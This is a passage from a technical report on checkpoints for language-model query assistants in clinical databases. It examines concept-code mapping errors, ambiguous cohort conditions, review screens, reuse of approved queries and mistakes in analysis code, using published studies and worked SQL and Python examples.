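| One model that searches and writes the query | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| With a second model that only searches for concepts | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
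| With the second model and a medical vocabulary | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The values are averages over the 100 questions, so F1 cannot be calculated exactly from the other two columns. Giving the search to a separate model raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.51, and access to the vocabulary, which links brand names to ingredients, raised it further to 0.85.

When the system processed 82 real staff questions one at a time, its F1 score was 0.68 both with and without the vocabulary. Perhaps staff mostly use words that already appear in the local concept names. A vocabulary helps most with unfamiliar names, and the people who ask about them may also be the least able to notice a wrong match.

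### Wrong terms and missing terms

A model can add a term that the user never asked for, or leave one out. Wickramarachchi and colleagues measured both in AskBeacon, in a set of 100 questions with conditions such as a disease. They tried both versions of the design, the one with separate prompts and the one that converts SQL into the form. With GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the results were:

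| Design | Correct terms | Missed terms | Added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| SQL converted into the form | 81% | 19% | 2.5% |

The two rows are not strictly comparable because they seem to use different denominators. The separate-prompt figures add up to 100%, while in the SQL row the correct and missed terms add up to 100% without the added ones. But every model tested missed fewer terms and added more with separate prompts than with SQL. Models missed at most 5% and added at least 22% with separate prompts, compared with at least 19% missed and at most 18% added with SQL.

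The instructions probably explain most of this. Under the separate prompt, the model must list any conditions in the question, whether or not the database has a field for them. The SQL prompt includes the database's layout, and the model must not add anything that isn't in it, so it leaves out terms it cannot place.

At a checkpoint, a term the model has added is easier to notice than one it has dropped. Suppose a researcher asks for people with Parkinson's disease and depression. If the model adds "tremor", the word appears on the form and the researcher can delete it. If the model drops "depression", the form shows only "Parkinson's disease", which is correct but incomplete. The count will be too high, and the researcher will notice the omission only by comparing the form with the original question.

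Dropped phrases also occur in real use. A data analyst in Nottinghamshire asked for the prevalence of personality disorders among people aged 15 and over. According to Boyle and colleagues, the assistant did not find a concept for the age limit, wrongly proceeded as if none existed, and gave an approximate answer.

Software can show users a dropped phrase by printing the question above the form and marking every phrase that has no match. A design that adds too many terms is safer than one that drops terms, but only if users read the form and delete what doesn't belong.

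Wickramarachchi and colleagues write that validation in the user interface handles both missing and added terms. They make this claim in one sentence of the preprint's supplement and report no test of it, and their published paper reports no user test either. The claim is plausible for added terms, but for missing terms it depends on whether users compare the form with their question, which nobody measured.

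A code missing from a concept set is harder to spot than a dropped phrase, because the reviewer can't find it by checking the query against the question. Lee, Jang and colleagues ran some of their generated queries on the records of nearly five million patients at Asan Medical Center in Seoul, and compared the patients they found with those found using concept sets that a US research network had validated. The Jaccard index, which is the number of patients in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.81 for type 1 diabetes and 0.03 for type 2 diabetes.

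Every patient the type 2 query returned was in the reference group, so its precision was perfect and its Jaccard index equals its recall. It returned about 3 of every 100 patients it should have. Lee, Jang and colleagues think the likely cause was that the query left out narrower codes. A clinician who checked the list of terms would have seen "type 2 diabetes" and approved it, but someone who looked at the patient count might have noticed that it was far too low for a large hospital.

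### What the screen should show

Criteria2Query, from Columbia University, turns the entry criteria of a clinical trial into a query on an OMOP database. It is a useful example because it shows the medical terms on the screen and lets people edit them. *Criteria2Query 3.0 Powered by Generative Large Language Models* (Park, Fang and Weng, 2023) describes the version built on GPT-4, and a full paper, *Criteria2Query 3.0*, followed in 2024.

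The user pastes in the criteria, and GPT-4 marks each medical term and gives it a category, such as condition, drug or measurement. It also records any value, time limit or negation attached to the term. USAGI then matches each term to a standard concept. The user can change the terms and the matches. Next, GPT-4 writes the SQL from the original criteria and the concept numbers. Finally, GPT-4 receives the SQL and the concept names in a separate prompt and writes an explanation in plain English.

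Letting users correct the matches before GPT-4 writes any SQL is sensible, but they could have to correct about two of every three terms. Lee, Jang and colleagues found that USAGI's top match was right only about a third of the time on the same kind of text.

After the editing, GPT-4 copies the concept numbers into the SQL. If the query fails, the system has the SQL repaired and runs it again automatically. A number could change during copying or repair, and nobody would know unless software compared the final SQL with the numbers on the user's screen.

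Fang and colleagues logged how people used such a screen in the previous version of the software, which had a similar editor but no generative model. Ten research coordinators each worked through two Alzheimer's trials. On average, they deleted 5.35 concepts per trial, added 1.80 and changed 1.55. In one trial, the software had recognized only "mood" in the phrase "mood stabilizer", so a coordinator deleted the match and entered the right concept.

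The coordinators deleted concepts three times as often as they added them, but this is only weak evidence that people notice wrong terms more readily than missing ones. Fang and colleagues attribute the deletions largely to concepts that were too vague to query, such as "multimorbidity", and they did not count the concepts that the coordinators should have added but didn't. Adding a concept also takes more skill, because the user has to know what to search for. The coordinators were least satisfied with the search function, at 3.6 out of 5, and those without experience of screening patients tended to avoid looking up standard concepts.

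A better screen would do some of that searching in advance. For the pharmacist's question it might look like this, with invented patient numbers:

| Words in the question | Concept | What it is | Patients, last 3 months | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | Pertuzumab | Antibody for breast cancer | 30 | Yes |
| PERT | Pancreatin | Digestive enzymes, including Creon | 2,100 | No |

The description matters more than the code because a reviewer cannot check a number such as 44054006 by eye, though an analyst will want the code for the record. SNOMED's full names end with the type of concept in brackets, such as "(finding)", which helps a reviewer tell a diagnosis from a procedure with a similar name. Boyle and colleagues' search model also writes a short reason for each choice, for example that semaglutide is the generic form of Ozempic. If the user saw a reason like that for pertuzumab,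 the mistake would be hard to overlook.

Few people will read all 163 codes in the Nottinghamshire set for type 2 diabetes, but if software sorts them by number of patients, a reviewer can start with the codes that affect the answer most. The hospital's own software can supply the counts without sending them to the language model. *The PRISM semantic cohort builder* describes a search tool for medical imaging collections that does something similar. When a user types "lung a", the tool lists matching terms, with coloured bars showing how many records have each value.

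However, counts for the selected codes don't show whether a code is missing. To make a missing code visible, the screen also has to list codes just outside the set, such as unselected narrower codes and close neighbours, again with the largest counts first. If missing narrower codes did cause the failure in Seoul, such a list would have shown nearly all of the hospital's type 2 diabetes patients under codes that the query left out. None of the papers on these systems reports testing such a list.

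A plain text box makes omissions harder to notice. *Changing the Paradigm from Dynamic Queries to LLM-generated SQL Queries* (2025) proposes one for the French national health database, which has more than 3,000 variables, far too many for menus and sliders. The paper acknowledges that users no longer see all the filtering criteria. Without an empty menu for smoking status, for example, a researcher may not think to consider smoking. The paper also proposes bringing back menus and sliders on request, which would restore some of those reminders.

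### When experts choose different codes

Published code lists suggest that experts often disagree about which codes define a condition, although all of the above assumes that a competent reviewer would recognize the right list. *Variation in Primary Care Diagnostic Codes Used to Define Health Conditions* (Kelly, MacRae and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 lists, covering eight common conditions, that researchers had deposited in a UK library. The eight asthma lists ranged from 39 to 247 codes, and the eight hypertension lists had no code in common.

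They measured agreement with kappa, a score that is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Depression scored 0.51, and every other condition scored below 0.25. Autism and type 2 diabetes scored below zero.

The diabetes score overstates the disagreement between the three lists. They share 96 codes, which make up more than 90% of each of the two shorter lists. The third list has 645 codes. With this much overlap, the score can fall below zero only if the calculation ignores the many thousands of codes that all three lists leave out. Researchers also build lists for different purposes. A study of new asthma cases should leave out "asthma resolved", while a study of everyone who ever had asthma should include it.

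However, Kelly and colleagues judged 10% of the codes to be mistakes, either unrelated to the condition or too vague to indicate it. "Cardiac asthma", for example, is breathlessness caused by heart failure, not asthma. Interviews in *Concept Libraries for Repeatable and Reusable Research* help explain how such codes get in. Researchers described searching the web for other people's lists and copying codes by hand, sometimes for days, and they could miss obscure codes or pick up irrelevant ones.

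Different lists can select mostly the same patients. *Identifying clinical features in primary care electronic health record studies* describes a panel that voted on codes for shortness of breath. When the researchers kept only the 44 codes on which the panel fully agreed, they lost six of 7,879 patients. Clinicians evidently used the disputed codes very rarely. In Seoul, by contrast, the query for type 2 diabetes lost nearly everyone. The number of patients lost depends on how often clinicians use the missing codes, and a reviewer cannot learn that from the list without patient counts.

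Careful research teams have more than one person check a code list. *Systematic approach to outcome assessment from coded electronic healthcare records* describes the procedure for DaRe2THINK, a trial within England's National Health Service. Two people independently mark each code for inclusion, exclusion or further review, a senior investigator resolves disagreements, and clinical experts review the resulting list. The team then compares the share of patients identified with each list against published figures and data from the scheme that pays general practices for good care.

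That last comparison can expose missing codes that every reviewer overlooked. If a list finds only a third of the expected diabetes patients, something is wrong with it, even if every code on it is correct. A query assistant could show the same comparison beside its count, at least for common diseases. There may be no published figure for a question like the pharmacist's, so the reviewer would have to know roughly how many local patients take pancreatic enzymes.

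## Confirming the query's conditions and logic

A general practitioner asked the Nottinghamshire query assistant to list "the new hypertension diagnoses in the last 12 months", a request that Boyle and colleagues class as clinical audit. Even with a perfect concept set for hypertension, two competent analysts could write different queries and get different lists, because the codes identify the disease but don't specify what makes a diagnosis new or which date must fall within the 12 months.

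### What the codes leave open

Someone still has to answer at least five questions:

- Which dates count? "The last 12 months" may mean the past 365 days or the last 12 complete calendar months, and the date may be the day of the diagnosis or the day someone typed it in.
- Does the query want a patient's first diagnosis or any diagnosis?
- How do AND and OR group together? SQL applies AND before OR, so "diabetes OR hypertension AND statin" returns everyone with diabetes, whether or not they take a statin, plus the people with hypertension who do.
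- Whom does the query exclude, and over what period? "No insulin" may mean none in the past year or none ever.
- Does it count patients, diagnoses or hospital stays?

The answer to one question can change the meaning of another. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi discuss a request for patients with chronic kidney disease who never took heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, before their kidney diagnosis. Doctors often record a long-term disease more than once, so a patient might have a first kidney diagnosis in 2018, heparin in 2020 and a second kidney diagnosis in 2021. This patient qualifies if the query checks for heparin before the first diagnosis, but not if it checks before the second. Their rewritten request specifies the first diagnosis.

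A clinician can usually settle such points quickly when asked. In the user study by Lee and colleagues, the system asked for clarification 42 times, and one reply was enough in 36 of those cases. The researchers judged that 27 of the 42 cases depended on knowledge of medicine or of hospital records, so better wording alone would not have prevented them. But a system can ask only about the ambiguities it detects, and the user may never find out how it resolved the others.

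### Six patients, three counts

To see how much these choices matter, suppose a practice has six patients with hypertension in their records. The query runs on 30 June 2026, and its window starts on 1 July 2025.

| Patient | Joined the practice | Hypertension diagnoses on record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 14 October 2025 |
| B | 2012 | 3 September 2025, 20 January 2026 |
| C | 2008 | 5 May 2019, 11 November 2025 |
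| D | January 2026 | 8 January 2026 |
| E | 2005 | 2 February 2017 |
| F | 2001 | 12 March 2022, 9 February 2026, 4 May 2026 |

"New hypertension diagnoses in the last 12 months" has at least three reasonable readings:

| Reading | Patients | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Any hypertension diagnosis dated within the window | A, B, C, D, F | 5 |
| First hypertension diagnosis on record falls within the window | A, B, D | 3 |
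| As above, with at least 12 months of earlier records | A, B | 2 |

The counts of three and two differ because of patient D, who joined the practice in January 2026. A doctor entered the diagnosis that week, but D may have had high blood pressure for ten years under another practice. A researcher measuring how often people develop hypertension should leave D out. A doctor checking that every patient new to the hypertension list has had a blood test should probably keep D in. The count of five might suit a manager who wants the number of patients who had the condition recorded this year. A query that counted diagnoses instead of patients would return seven.

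On an OMOP database, a query for the second reading could look like this:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM (
  SELECT person_id, MIN(condition_start_date) AS first_date
  FROM condition_occurrence
  WHERE condition_concept_id IN (SELECT concept_id FROM hypertension_set)
  GROUP BY person_id
) AS f
WHERE f.first_date >= DATE '2025-07-01'
  AND f.first_date <= DATE '2026-06-30';
```

The part in brackets finds each patient's earliest hypertension diagnosis, and the last two lines keep the patients whose earliest diagnosis falls within the window. If the model puts the date limits inside the brackets instead, the count rises from three to five. The query then finds each patient's earliest diagnosis within the window, so it ignores patient C's diagnosis from 2019. Both versions run without errors and contain nearly the same lines, so a reviewer who reads quickly could easily approve the wrong one.

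### How often models get the conditions right

Far, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model chatbot-based text-to-SQL application for database analyses in liver diseases*, tested a query chatbot at the University of California, San Francisco. The chatbot used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Two team members who often worked with the data wrote 30 questions about 2,420 patients with liver cancer, and a data scientist wrote the reference answers. All the data were in one table, so the model did not have to match rows across tables.

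The team built two versions of the chatbot. One gave the model a description of every column in the table. The other searched for columns whose names or values resembled the question and showed the model only those.

| | With column descriptions | With column search |
|---|---|---|
| Question interpreted correctly | 22 of 30 (73.3%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| SQL correct | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 16 of 30 (53.3%) |

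With so few questions, the difference between the versions could be chance. In both, though, most failures seem to have begun with a misreading of the question. The first version produced 11 wrong queries and misinterpreted eight questions, so only about three queries were wrong because of the coding alone. This is fairly encouraging for checkpoints, because a clinician who can't read SQL may still recognize a misreading if the screen shows how the question was interpreted.

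Some of the misreadings would have been hard to notice. One question asked for the median MELD score of patients over 70 listed for transplant. MELD measures the severity of liver disease, and the table had one column for the score before the transplant evaluation and another for the score at transplant. The two versions of the chatbot chose different columns. Far and colleagues count the earlier score as correct because the question was about patients on the waiting list. Neither query restricted the results to those patients, so both could have included people who weren't on the list unless the table contained only listed patients.

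Another question was to compare patients "over 70 vs under 70". The SQL put patients with an age above 70 in one group and labelled everyone else "Under 70". The second group therefore includes patients aged exactly 70, and would also include anyone whose age is missing. Far and colleagues accepted the result as valid, and the effect on a median is probably small, but a reviewer who saw only the two labels could not have noticed the problem.

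Models also do worse as the logic gets harder. *Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 633 tasks on hospital records, with time windows and comparisons between groups of similar patients. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 85.5% on the easy tasks and 67.2% on the hard ones. Newer models would probably do better on both tests, but even a perfect programmer could not tell from the question alone whether the general practitioner wanted patient D on the list.

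### Nine teams, nine cohorts

Human experts also disagree about conditions, even when they work from the same codes and a careful written description. In *Reproducible variability* (Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues, 2023), nine teams tried to rebuild the same cohort from a published paper. The paper studied people with type 2 diabetes and chronic lung disease who started a GLP-1 drug, the class that includes semaglutide. The organizers chose it partly because its methods were described fully.

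All 54 participants knew OMOP and the OHDSI tools. Each team had at least one health data specialist and one epidemiologist or clinician, and had a full day to build the cohort in ATLAS. The organizers supplied the concept sets so that only the logic could vary. They had already built a reference version with the paper's original author. It had ten criteria and selected 6,196 patients.

The nine teams produced nine different cohorts, ranging from 2,159 to 63,619 patients. All nine reproduced two simple criteria, an age over 17 and a year of earlier records. On average, teams matched the reference on only four of the ten criteria, and none matched it on more than six. *OHDSI Reproducibility Challenge* (Ostropolets, 2022), a set of slides about the exercise, reports that every team was nevertheless confident that it had translated the paper's logic.

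The cohorts also contained mostly different people. In the slides, each team's overlap with the reference, measured by the Jaccard index, ranges from 0% to 35.4%, with a median of 15.3%. The journal article gives a median of 9.4%, which must be a mistake because it lies outside the article's own range for the middle half of the teams (15.3% to 16.2%).

One sentence in the original paper caused much of the trouble. It required at least one inpatient or two outpatient encounters with diabetes and lung disease, based on diagnoses or medication. It left unclear whether both diseases had to come up at the same visit, whether an inhaler prescription could stand in for a diagnosis of lung disease, and whether the day of the first GLP-1 prescription counted as part of the year before it. The teams implemented the sentence in four different ways.

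The reference matched none of the four. It required only one diabetes diagnosis, from any kind of visit, and counted a lung drug only if the patient also had a lung diagnosis. A reader would struggle to infer that rule from the sentence, but it was right because the original author said it was the intended meaning.

A written question therefore often has no single correct query, because a query can be correct only for a particular person who has decided what the question means. Clinicians reviewing queries for their own questions can make that decision at the checkpoint, as the original author could. An analyst reviewing a query for a colleague is in the same position as the nine teams, so the analyst's confidence is poor evidence that the query is right.

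The exercise probably overstates the problem for everyday queries. It covered one study with unusually intricate criteria, and it tested whether teams could recover the author's meaning from the published text, whereas a hospital analyst can usually ask the clinician what they meant. Ostropolets and colleagues conclude that researchers should publish their code, with the text as a supplement. This recommendation also serves the interests of the OHDSI community, which makes ATLAS and hosted the exercise, but the results support it.

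Ambiguity in the questions also affects how to read accuracy scores. Far and colleagues compared the chatbot's answers with one data scientist's reading of each question. Some queries scored as wrong may have followed another reasonable reading, and some scored as right may not have matched what the clinician wanted.

### What the reviewer sees

Since the reviewer has to decide between readings, the screen has to make the chosen reading visible. Existing systems show queries in four main ways, here applied to the hypertension question:

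| Display | What the reviewer would see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | The nine lines above | Few clinicians can read it, and the position of a line can change the answer |
| Form | Diagnosis: hypertension. Occurrence: first. From: 1 July 2025. To: 30 June 2026. Earlier records required: none. Count: patients | It cannot express logic for which it has no field |
| Logical form | "Hypertension, first diagnosis in last 12 months" | It hides whatever is inside the named concept |
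| Plain-language explanation | "Patients newly diagnosed with hypertension in the past year" | It may not match the query |

For this question, the form is probably the best of the four. "Earlier records required: none" shows the doctor that a choice exists, and may remind them of patients like D. The SQL doesn't show this choice, because it contains only the conditions that the query imposes. A form works less well for a question with several layers of AND, OR and NOT. A logical form is clearer there, because brackets show which conditions belong together.

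Most clinicians would find the explanation easiest to read, but its reliability depends on what produced it. Fixed software like Xu and colleagues' might describe the SQL above as: "Find each patient's earliest hypertension diagnosis on record. Keep patients for whom this date is between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. Count patients." For the faulty version, with the date limits inside the brackets, it would print: "Find each patient's earliest hypertension diagnosis between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. Count patients." A clinician who compared the two could see that the second leaves out diagnoses before 1 July 2025.

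A language model might describe both versions as "patients newly diagnosed with hypertension in the past year", especially if it was also given the question. This repeats the user's request, so the user will naturally agree with it. The fixed software is never given the question, so it cannot repeat it. Engineers can also test such software once, on thousands of queries, and then trust it on the next one. Someone has to read the SQL each time to check a model's explanation, and the explanation was supposed to save that work.

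Ostropolets and colleagues point out that software can generate a description from code automatically, but nobody can reliably generate code from a description, because the description may leave things out. But a compiled explanation of a long query may be almost as hard to follow as the SQL, and it cannot show what a column means. For example, the San Francisco team's table stored the earlier MELD score in a column called `meld_pre_last`, and a literal translation would repeat that name.

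*MedSQLX* (Nguyen, Riaz and colleagues, 2026) contains an example of a model's code diverging from its stated assumptions. In the system it describes, one language model lists the points that a question leaves open, and another picks the most plausible reading of each. The system then adds these assumptions to the instructions for writing the code. One question was whether a patient's potassium levels were "unusually volatile". The recorded assumption was that volatility means the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings spread. The system could not determine the time frame and left it to the code-writing stage.

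The finished code divides the standard deviation by the average and calls a patient volatile if the result is above 0.1. It sets no time frame, so it uses every potassium reading on record. A doctor shown only the list of assumptions would have approved a different measure and never seen the 0.1 cutoff. Another language model had checked the code and found it clinically sound, which it may well be, but it does not match the assumptions.

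### The Nottinghamshire assistant

Boyle and colleagues built the Nottinghamshire assistant, ClinQueryAgent, around a logical form that clinicians can read. The language model runs on an outside company's computers, while the patient records stay behind a firewall inside the health service's network. The model can only search the names of the local concepts, submit a logical form, and create a link to a results page.

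When the model submits a logical form, software inside the network compiles and runs it, then stores the resulting group of patients. The model gives the user a link, which the user opens inside the health service's own platform to see the list, count or chart. The software sends no result back to the model, so the model never receives a patient's name or even a total. This protects privacy well, but the model cannot detect when a query returns no patients or an implausibly large number.

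Boyle and colleagues argue that a logical form lets the user decide whether the logic matches the request, rather than whether to trust a language model. This is a good argument for AND, OR and NOT, which most clinicians can follow in a short expression, but it is weaker for time. In this system, a time window exists only if an analyst has already built it into a concept, such as "Semaglutide - last 3 months". The general practitioner's hypertension request therefore needs a ready-made concept for new diagnoses. If there is one, the analyst who built it has already chosen between five, three and two, and the doctor sees only the concept's name.

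The assistant also has no checkpoint on the query in the sense this report uses, because the query runs as soon as the model submits it. Once it has run, the user can read the logical form and ask for changes, either before or after opening the results. The developers could add a checkpoint by holding the query until the user approves the logical form. The extra wait would be short for queries that take seconds to build.

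#### Accuracy on real requests

To test the assistant, the developers collected 82 real requests from staff and wrote a reference query for each. They used the F1 score to measure how closely the patients the assistant found matched those the reference queries found. They first tested each request in a new chat, then all 82 one after another in a single chat.

| Set-up | Each request in a fresh chat | All 82 in one chat |
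|---|---|---|
| One model that searches and writes the query | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| With a second model that only searches for concepts | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| With the second model and a medical vocabulary | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The score fell to 0.12 because every search adds its results to the conversation, sometimes hundreds at a time. After dozens of questions, the model has to search through many irrelevant concepts. The second model prevents this by starting each search with an empty conversation and returning at most five candidates. It did slightly better in the long chat than in fresh ones, perhaps because earlier answers gave it useful context. Few real users would ask 82 questions in a row, so the low score shows a risk of long chats rather than the accuracy to expect in everyday use.

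An average F1 of 0.68 to 0.75 leaves a lot for a reviewer to catch. The average does not show how many queries were exactly right, because a few complete failures can lower it even when most queries are perfect. It also measures agreement with the developers' reading of each request, which may differ from what the staff member who typed "patients on tirzepide" meant.

These scores provide little evidence of how well the assistant handles time windows. For a second test, the developers adapted questions from a Bayer collection and removed every time condition because the platform could not express them. On the remaining 39 questions, the assistant scored between 0.61 and 0.68 in most set-ups, but 0.43 when a single model handled all the questions in one chat.

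#### Does opening a result mean that the query was right?

Between June 2025 and February 2026, 128 staff members had 354 chats with the assistant. They opened the results in 230 chats (65%) and gave feedback in 47 (13%). Boyle and colleagues interpret an opened result as a sign that the user considered the response potentially correct. They conclude that usage suggests most first drafts were acceptable.

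Their own figures allow a rough test of this idea, because some users both opened the result and rated the answer:

| User's rating | Chats | Result opened |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 29 | 24 (83%) |
| Not useful | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| No rating | 307 | 197 (64%) |

Users opened a smaller share of poorly rated results than of well-rated ones, but at least six of the 18 poorly rated chats were requests that the assistant could not carry out, such as "edit a user", and these probably produced no result to open. Without those six, users opened nine of 12 poorly rated results (75%), which is hardly different from the 83% for well-rated results, given such small numbers.

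The system's design also undermines the inference. The model never receives the count, so the chat cannot display it and users have to open the link to get an answer. Opening it probably shows only that they wanted the answer. The pharmacist who asked about PERT had good reason to open the link even though it led to the wrong patients. An analyst could test the inference better by checking a random sample of the 230 opened queries against what the users had asked for.

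The ratings are weak evidence of the answers' quality. Users rated 29 of 47 answers useful (62%), but people who choose to rate an answer may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Users can also rate a wrong answer as useful if nothing on the page reveals the error.

### Reusing approved queries

Hospitals ask many of the same questions every month, so reviewing each query from scratch would be wasteful. Harrold (2026), in *Health Care Analytics Challenges*, proposes that hospitals store each approved query as a "validated query triple" containing the question in plain words, the SQL, and the reasons for its conditions. One example is a query for hypertension readmissions that excludes planned transfers, with a note of the official rule behind the exclusion. Harrold calls the scheme human-in-the-loop knowledge governance, or HITL-KG.

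The reasons are the most valuable part for a later reviewer. A note such as "first diagnosis on record; new arrivals included because the practice has to check them too" would explain why the hypertension query includes patient D in its count. Harrold's main concern is staff turnover. If only one analyst knows that exclusion code 99 means transfer to a hospice, the hospital loses that knowledge when the analyst leaves.

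Harrold, who works for the company Yuimedi, presents the scheme as an untested proposal. In it, an expert reviews each new query after it has run but before anyone uses the answer. When a new question closely resembles a stored one, the system reuses the stored query without human review and logs the match for a later audit.

Automatic reuse saves the most work but is also the riskiest option. "New hypertension diagnoses in the last 12 months" and "hypertension diagnoses in the last 12 months" differ by only one word, and software that compares meanings would probably rate them as very similar. Yet among the six patients above, the first query should usually return three patients and the second five. It would be safer to reuse a query automatically only when the wording is identical, and otherwise to show the user the stored question and its reasons.

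Harrold compares the store to a ratchet because it keeps the hospital from slipping below the last approved standard. But the store would also preserve mistakes. If an expert approves the faulty hypertension query, everyone who asks the question afterwards gets the same wrong count, and its consistency from month to month makes it look reliable. Harrold accepts that approval is worthless if a junior analyst approves queries without understanding them. Harrold also suggests rerunning all stored queries whenever the database's layout changes and flagging those that fail. This would find queries that no longer run, but a query with a wrong condition would usually pass.

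*FD-NL2SQL* (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses approved queries as examples for new ones. It searches a database of published cancer trials that contains no patient records. A language model first splits a question into separate conditions, such as the type of cancer and the year. Software then finds approved queries with similar conditions, and a model writes new SQL guided by them. The user sees the SQL and its results, and an expert can accept, edit or reject the query. The system adds approved queries to its collection, which began with 500 questions written by an oncology scientist at the Mayo Clinic.

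The benefit varied widely between models. The table gives the share of 1,500 test questions on which each one returned exactly the right result:

| Model | Question only | With a few fixed examples | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 26.9% | 25.6% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 29.5% | 30.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.6% | 15.8% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.3% | 31.3% | 39.2% |

Qwen3 and GPT-5 nano gained the most, while GPT-5 mini scored barely higher than it had without any examples. The test favoured the system because the researchers had made the test questions by altering the same 500 questions that the system held as examples. A hospital's new questions would usually be less like its old ones. The full system also gave the models other help, such as a list of the values allowed in each column, so the approved examples may account for only part of the improvement.

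The collection also grows without anyone's approval. Software takes an approved query and changes one thing, for example "equal to 2018" to "2018 or later", or one column to another of the same kind. If the altered query runs and returns at least one row, a language model writes a question to go with it, and the pair joins the collection. This check catches only visible errors, but it also discards queries whose correct answer is "none", which is a common answer. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had 390 questions from Mayo clinicians that matched no trial.

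Suppose an expert is asked for trials from 2018 or later and approves a query for trials "after 2018", which leaves out 2018 itself. The query still returns plenty of trials, so the missing year is easy to overlook. The software might then produce variants for other cancers and drugs, each with the same mistake, and the model would use all of them when it next writes a query about dates. A hospital that used the method on patient records could likewise copy a misplaced date limit from new hypertension to new diabetes and new asthma. To undo this, the hospital would need a record of which queries came from which approval, so that withdrawing an approved query also withdraws its copies. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not describe such a record.

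## Confirming the analysis code

Suppose a clinician has confirmed the codes and conditions, and the query has returned exactly the right 100 patients. The clinician then asks what share of them went into hospital within a year, and a language model writes a short program to calculate it. The percentage can still be wrong, because the program involves choices that nobody has confirmed. Reviewing the code is optional in the published version of AskBeacon, so its users may never confirm those choices.

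### Choices that remain after extraction

The program often has to join tables by matching rows, and the joined table can list some patients many times and leave others out.

The way a program handles missing values can also change the result. Suppose 40 of 100 patients were admitted to hospital, 40 were not, and the data are missing for the other 20. The share admitted is 40% if the program counts those 20 as not admitted, and 50% if it drops them from the denominator. In pandas, a common Python library for working with tables, the standard command for an average skips missing values without a message, so it would give 50%. The equivalent command in R, a language for statistics, returns a missing value unless the programmer sets it to skip them, which makes the same oversight visible.

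Patients who leave partway through cause a related problem, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose that in the first six months 10 of the 100 patients go into hospital and 30 others move away, and that in the next six months 10 of the remaining 60 go into hospital. A program could give three different answers:

| Treatment of the 30 who moved away | Calculation | Share admitted within a year |
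|---|---|---|
| Count them as never admitted | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Leave them out altogether | 20 / 70 | 29% |
| Count them only while they were there (the Kaplan-Meier method) | 1 − (90/100 × 50/60) | 25% |

The last is usually best, but it assumes that people who moved away had the same risk as those who stayed. If many moved into nursing homes, even 25% is probably too low.

The program may also include a statistical test. To find out whether a new drug lowered blood pressure, an analyst normally compares each patient's readings from before and after treatment. If the model uses an ordinary two-group test instead, the program treats the readings as if they came from different people and can miss a real fall. Both tests run without errors and produce a p-value.

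### A join that turns 40% into 67%

Joins deserve a worked example because the mistake is easy to make and hard to see. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients have some outcome, such as a hospital admission. The model joins the patients to their prescriptions, perhaps because the clinician also asked about drugs. The 40 patients with the outcome have three prescriptions each, and the other 60 have one each. The model writes:

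```python
merged = patients.merge(prescriptions, on="person_id", how="left")
rate = merged["outcome"].mean()
```

The error is in the second line. It averages over rows, and after the join each row is a prescription instead of a patient. The joined table has 40 × 3 = 120 rows with the outcome and 60 without, so the rate comes out as 120/180, or 67%, instead of the correct 40%.

More generally, if a share *p* of patients have the outcome, with *a* rows each, and the rest have *b* rows each, the program computes

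rate = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula gives *p*, which is correct. The faulty program can therefore pass a test on tidy sample data but fail on real records, where sicker patients tend to have both more prescriptions and more admissions. It also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. With 180 rows, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 74%, while the correct one, based on 100 patients, runs from about 30% to 50%.

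One line between the other two exposes the mistake:

```python
assert len(merged) == len(patients)
```

This check stops the program unless the joined table has as many rows as there are patients. Here it has 180 rows for 100 patients, so the program stops instead of silently returning a wrong rate. The model can then compute the rate from the original patient table.

The test can miss errors if the model leaves out `how="left"`. Pandas then drops every patient who has no prescriptions, and the lost rows could in principle cancel out the duplicates. Comparing the list of patient IDs before and after the join catches these errors. Either test needs a trusted list of patients to compare against. Separating extraction from analysis provides one, because the clinician has already approved those 100 people.

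### Human analysts make these mistakes too

In 2018 the medical journal JAMA published a trial of a support programme for people in hospital with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Specially trained nurses helped half of the 240 patients manage their illness for three months. The programme seemed to reduce later hospital stays and emergency visits, and NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes research for doctors, reported the result.

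A programming error reversed the result of a COPD study published in JAMA. AJMC's *Journal Retracts, Republishes COPD Study After Authors Find Intervention Created Harm* (2019) reports that the researchers discovered the error, and that JAMA retracted the paper and published a corrected one. Over six months, patients in the programme had an average of 1.40 hospital stays and emergency visits for COPD, compared with 0.72 for patients who received usual care. Allen explains in *Data Management/Programming Errors*, a post on a University of California course website, that the two groups were labelled 1 and 2 in the data, and a programmer relabelled them 0 and 1 the wrong way round.

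In Python, such a mistake could look like this, if group 1 had received the programme:

```python
trial["programme"] = trial["group"].map({1: 0, 2: 1})
```

To catch the error by reading this line, a reviewer would have to know what 1 and 2 stood for. A better test would be to look up a few patients known to have seen the programme's nurses and check which group the code put them in. Counting rows would not have revealed the error, because no patient was lost or duplicated and the two groups were about the same size. Johns Hopkins, where the researchers worked, later introduced a verification process at the beginning and end of each trial analysis.

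A survey of general practices in 34 countries went wrong in a similar way. In their retraction notice for *Task shifting from general practitioners to practice assistants and nurses* (2022), Groenewegen, Boerma and colleagues explain that some doctors had answered "not applicable" because their practice had no nurse. According to the methods section, these answers counted as "no", but the code counted them as "yes". The other authors, the institute's internal reviewers and the journal's reviewers all missed the error. A reader found it after noticing that a figure did not match the supplementary tables. Anyone who had reviewed only the written method would have been right to approve it, because the method was correct.

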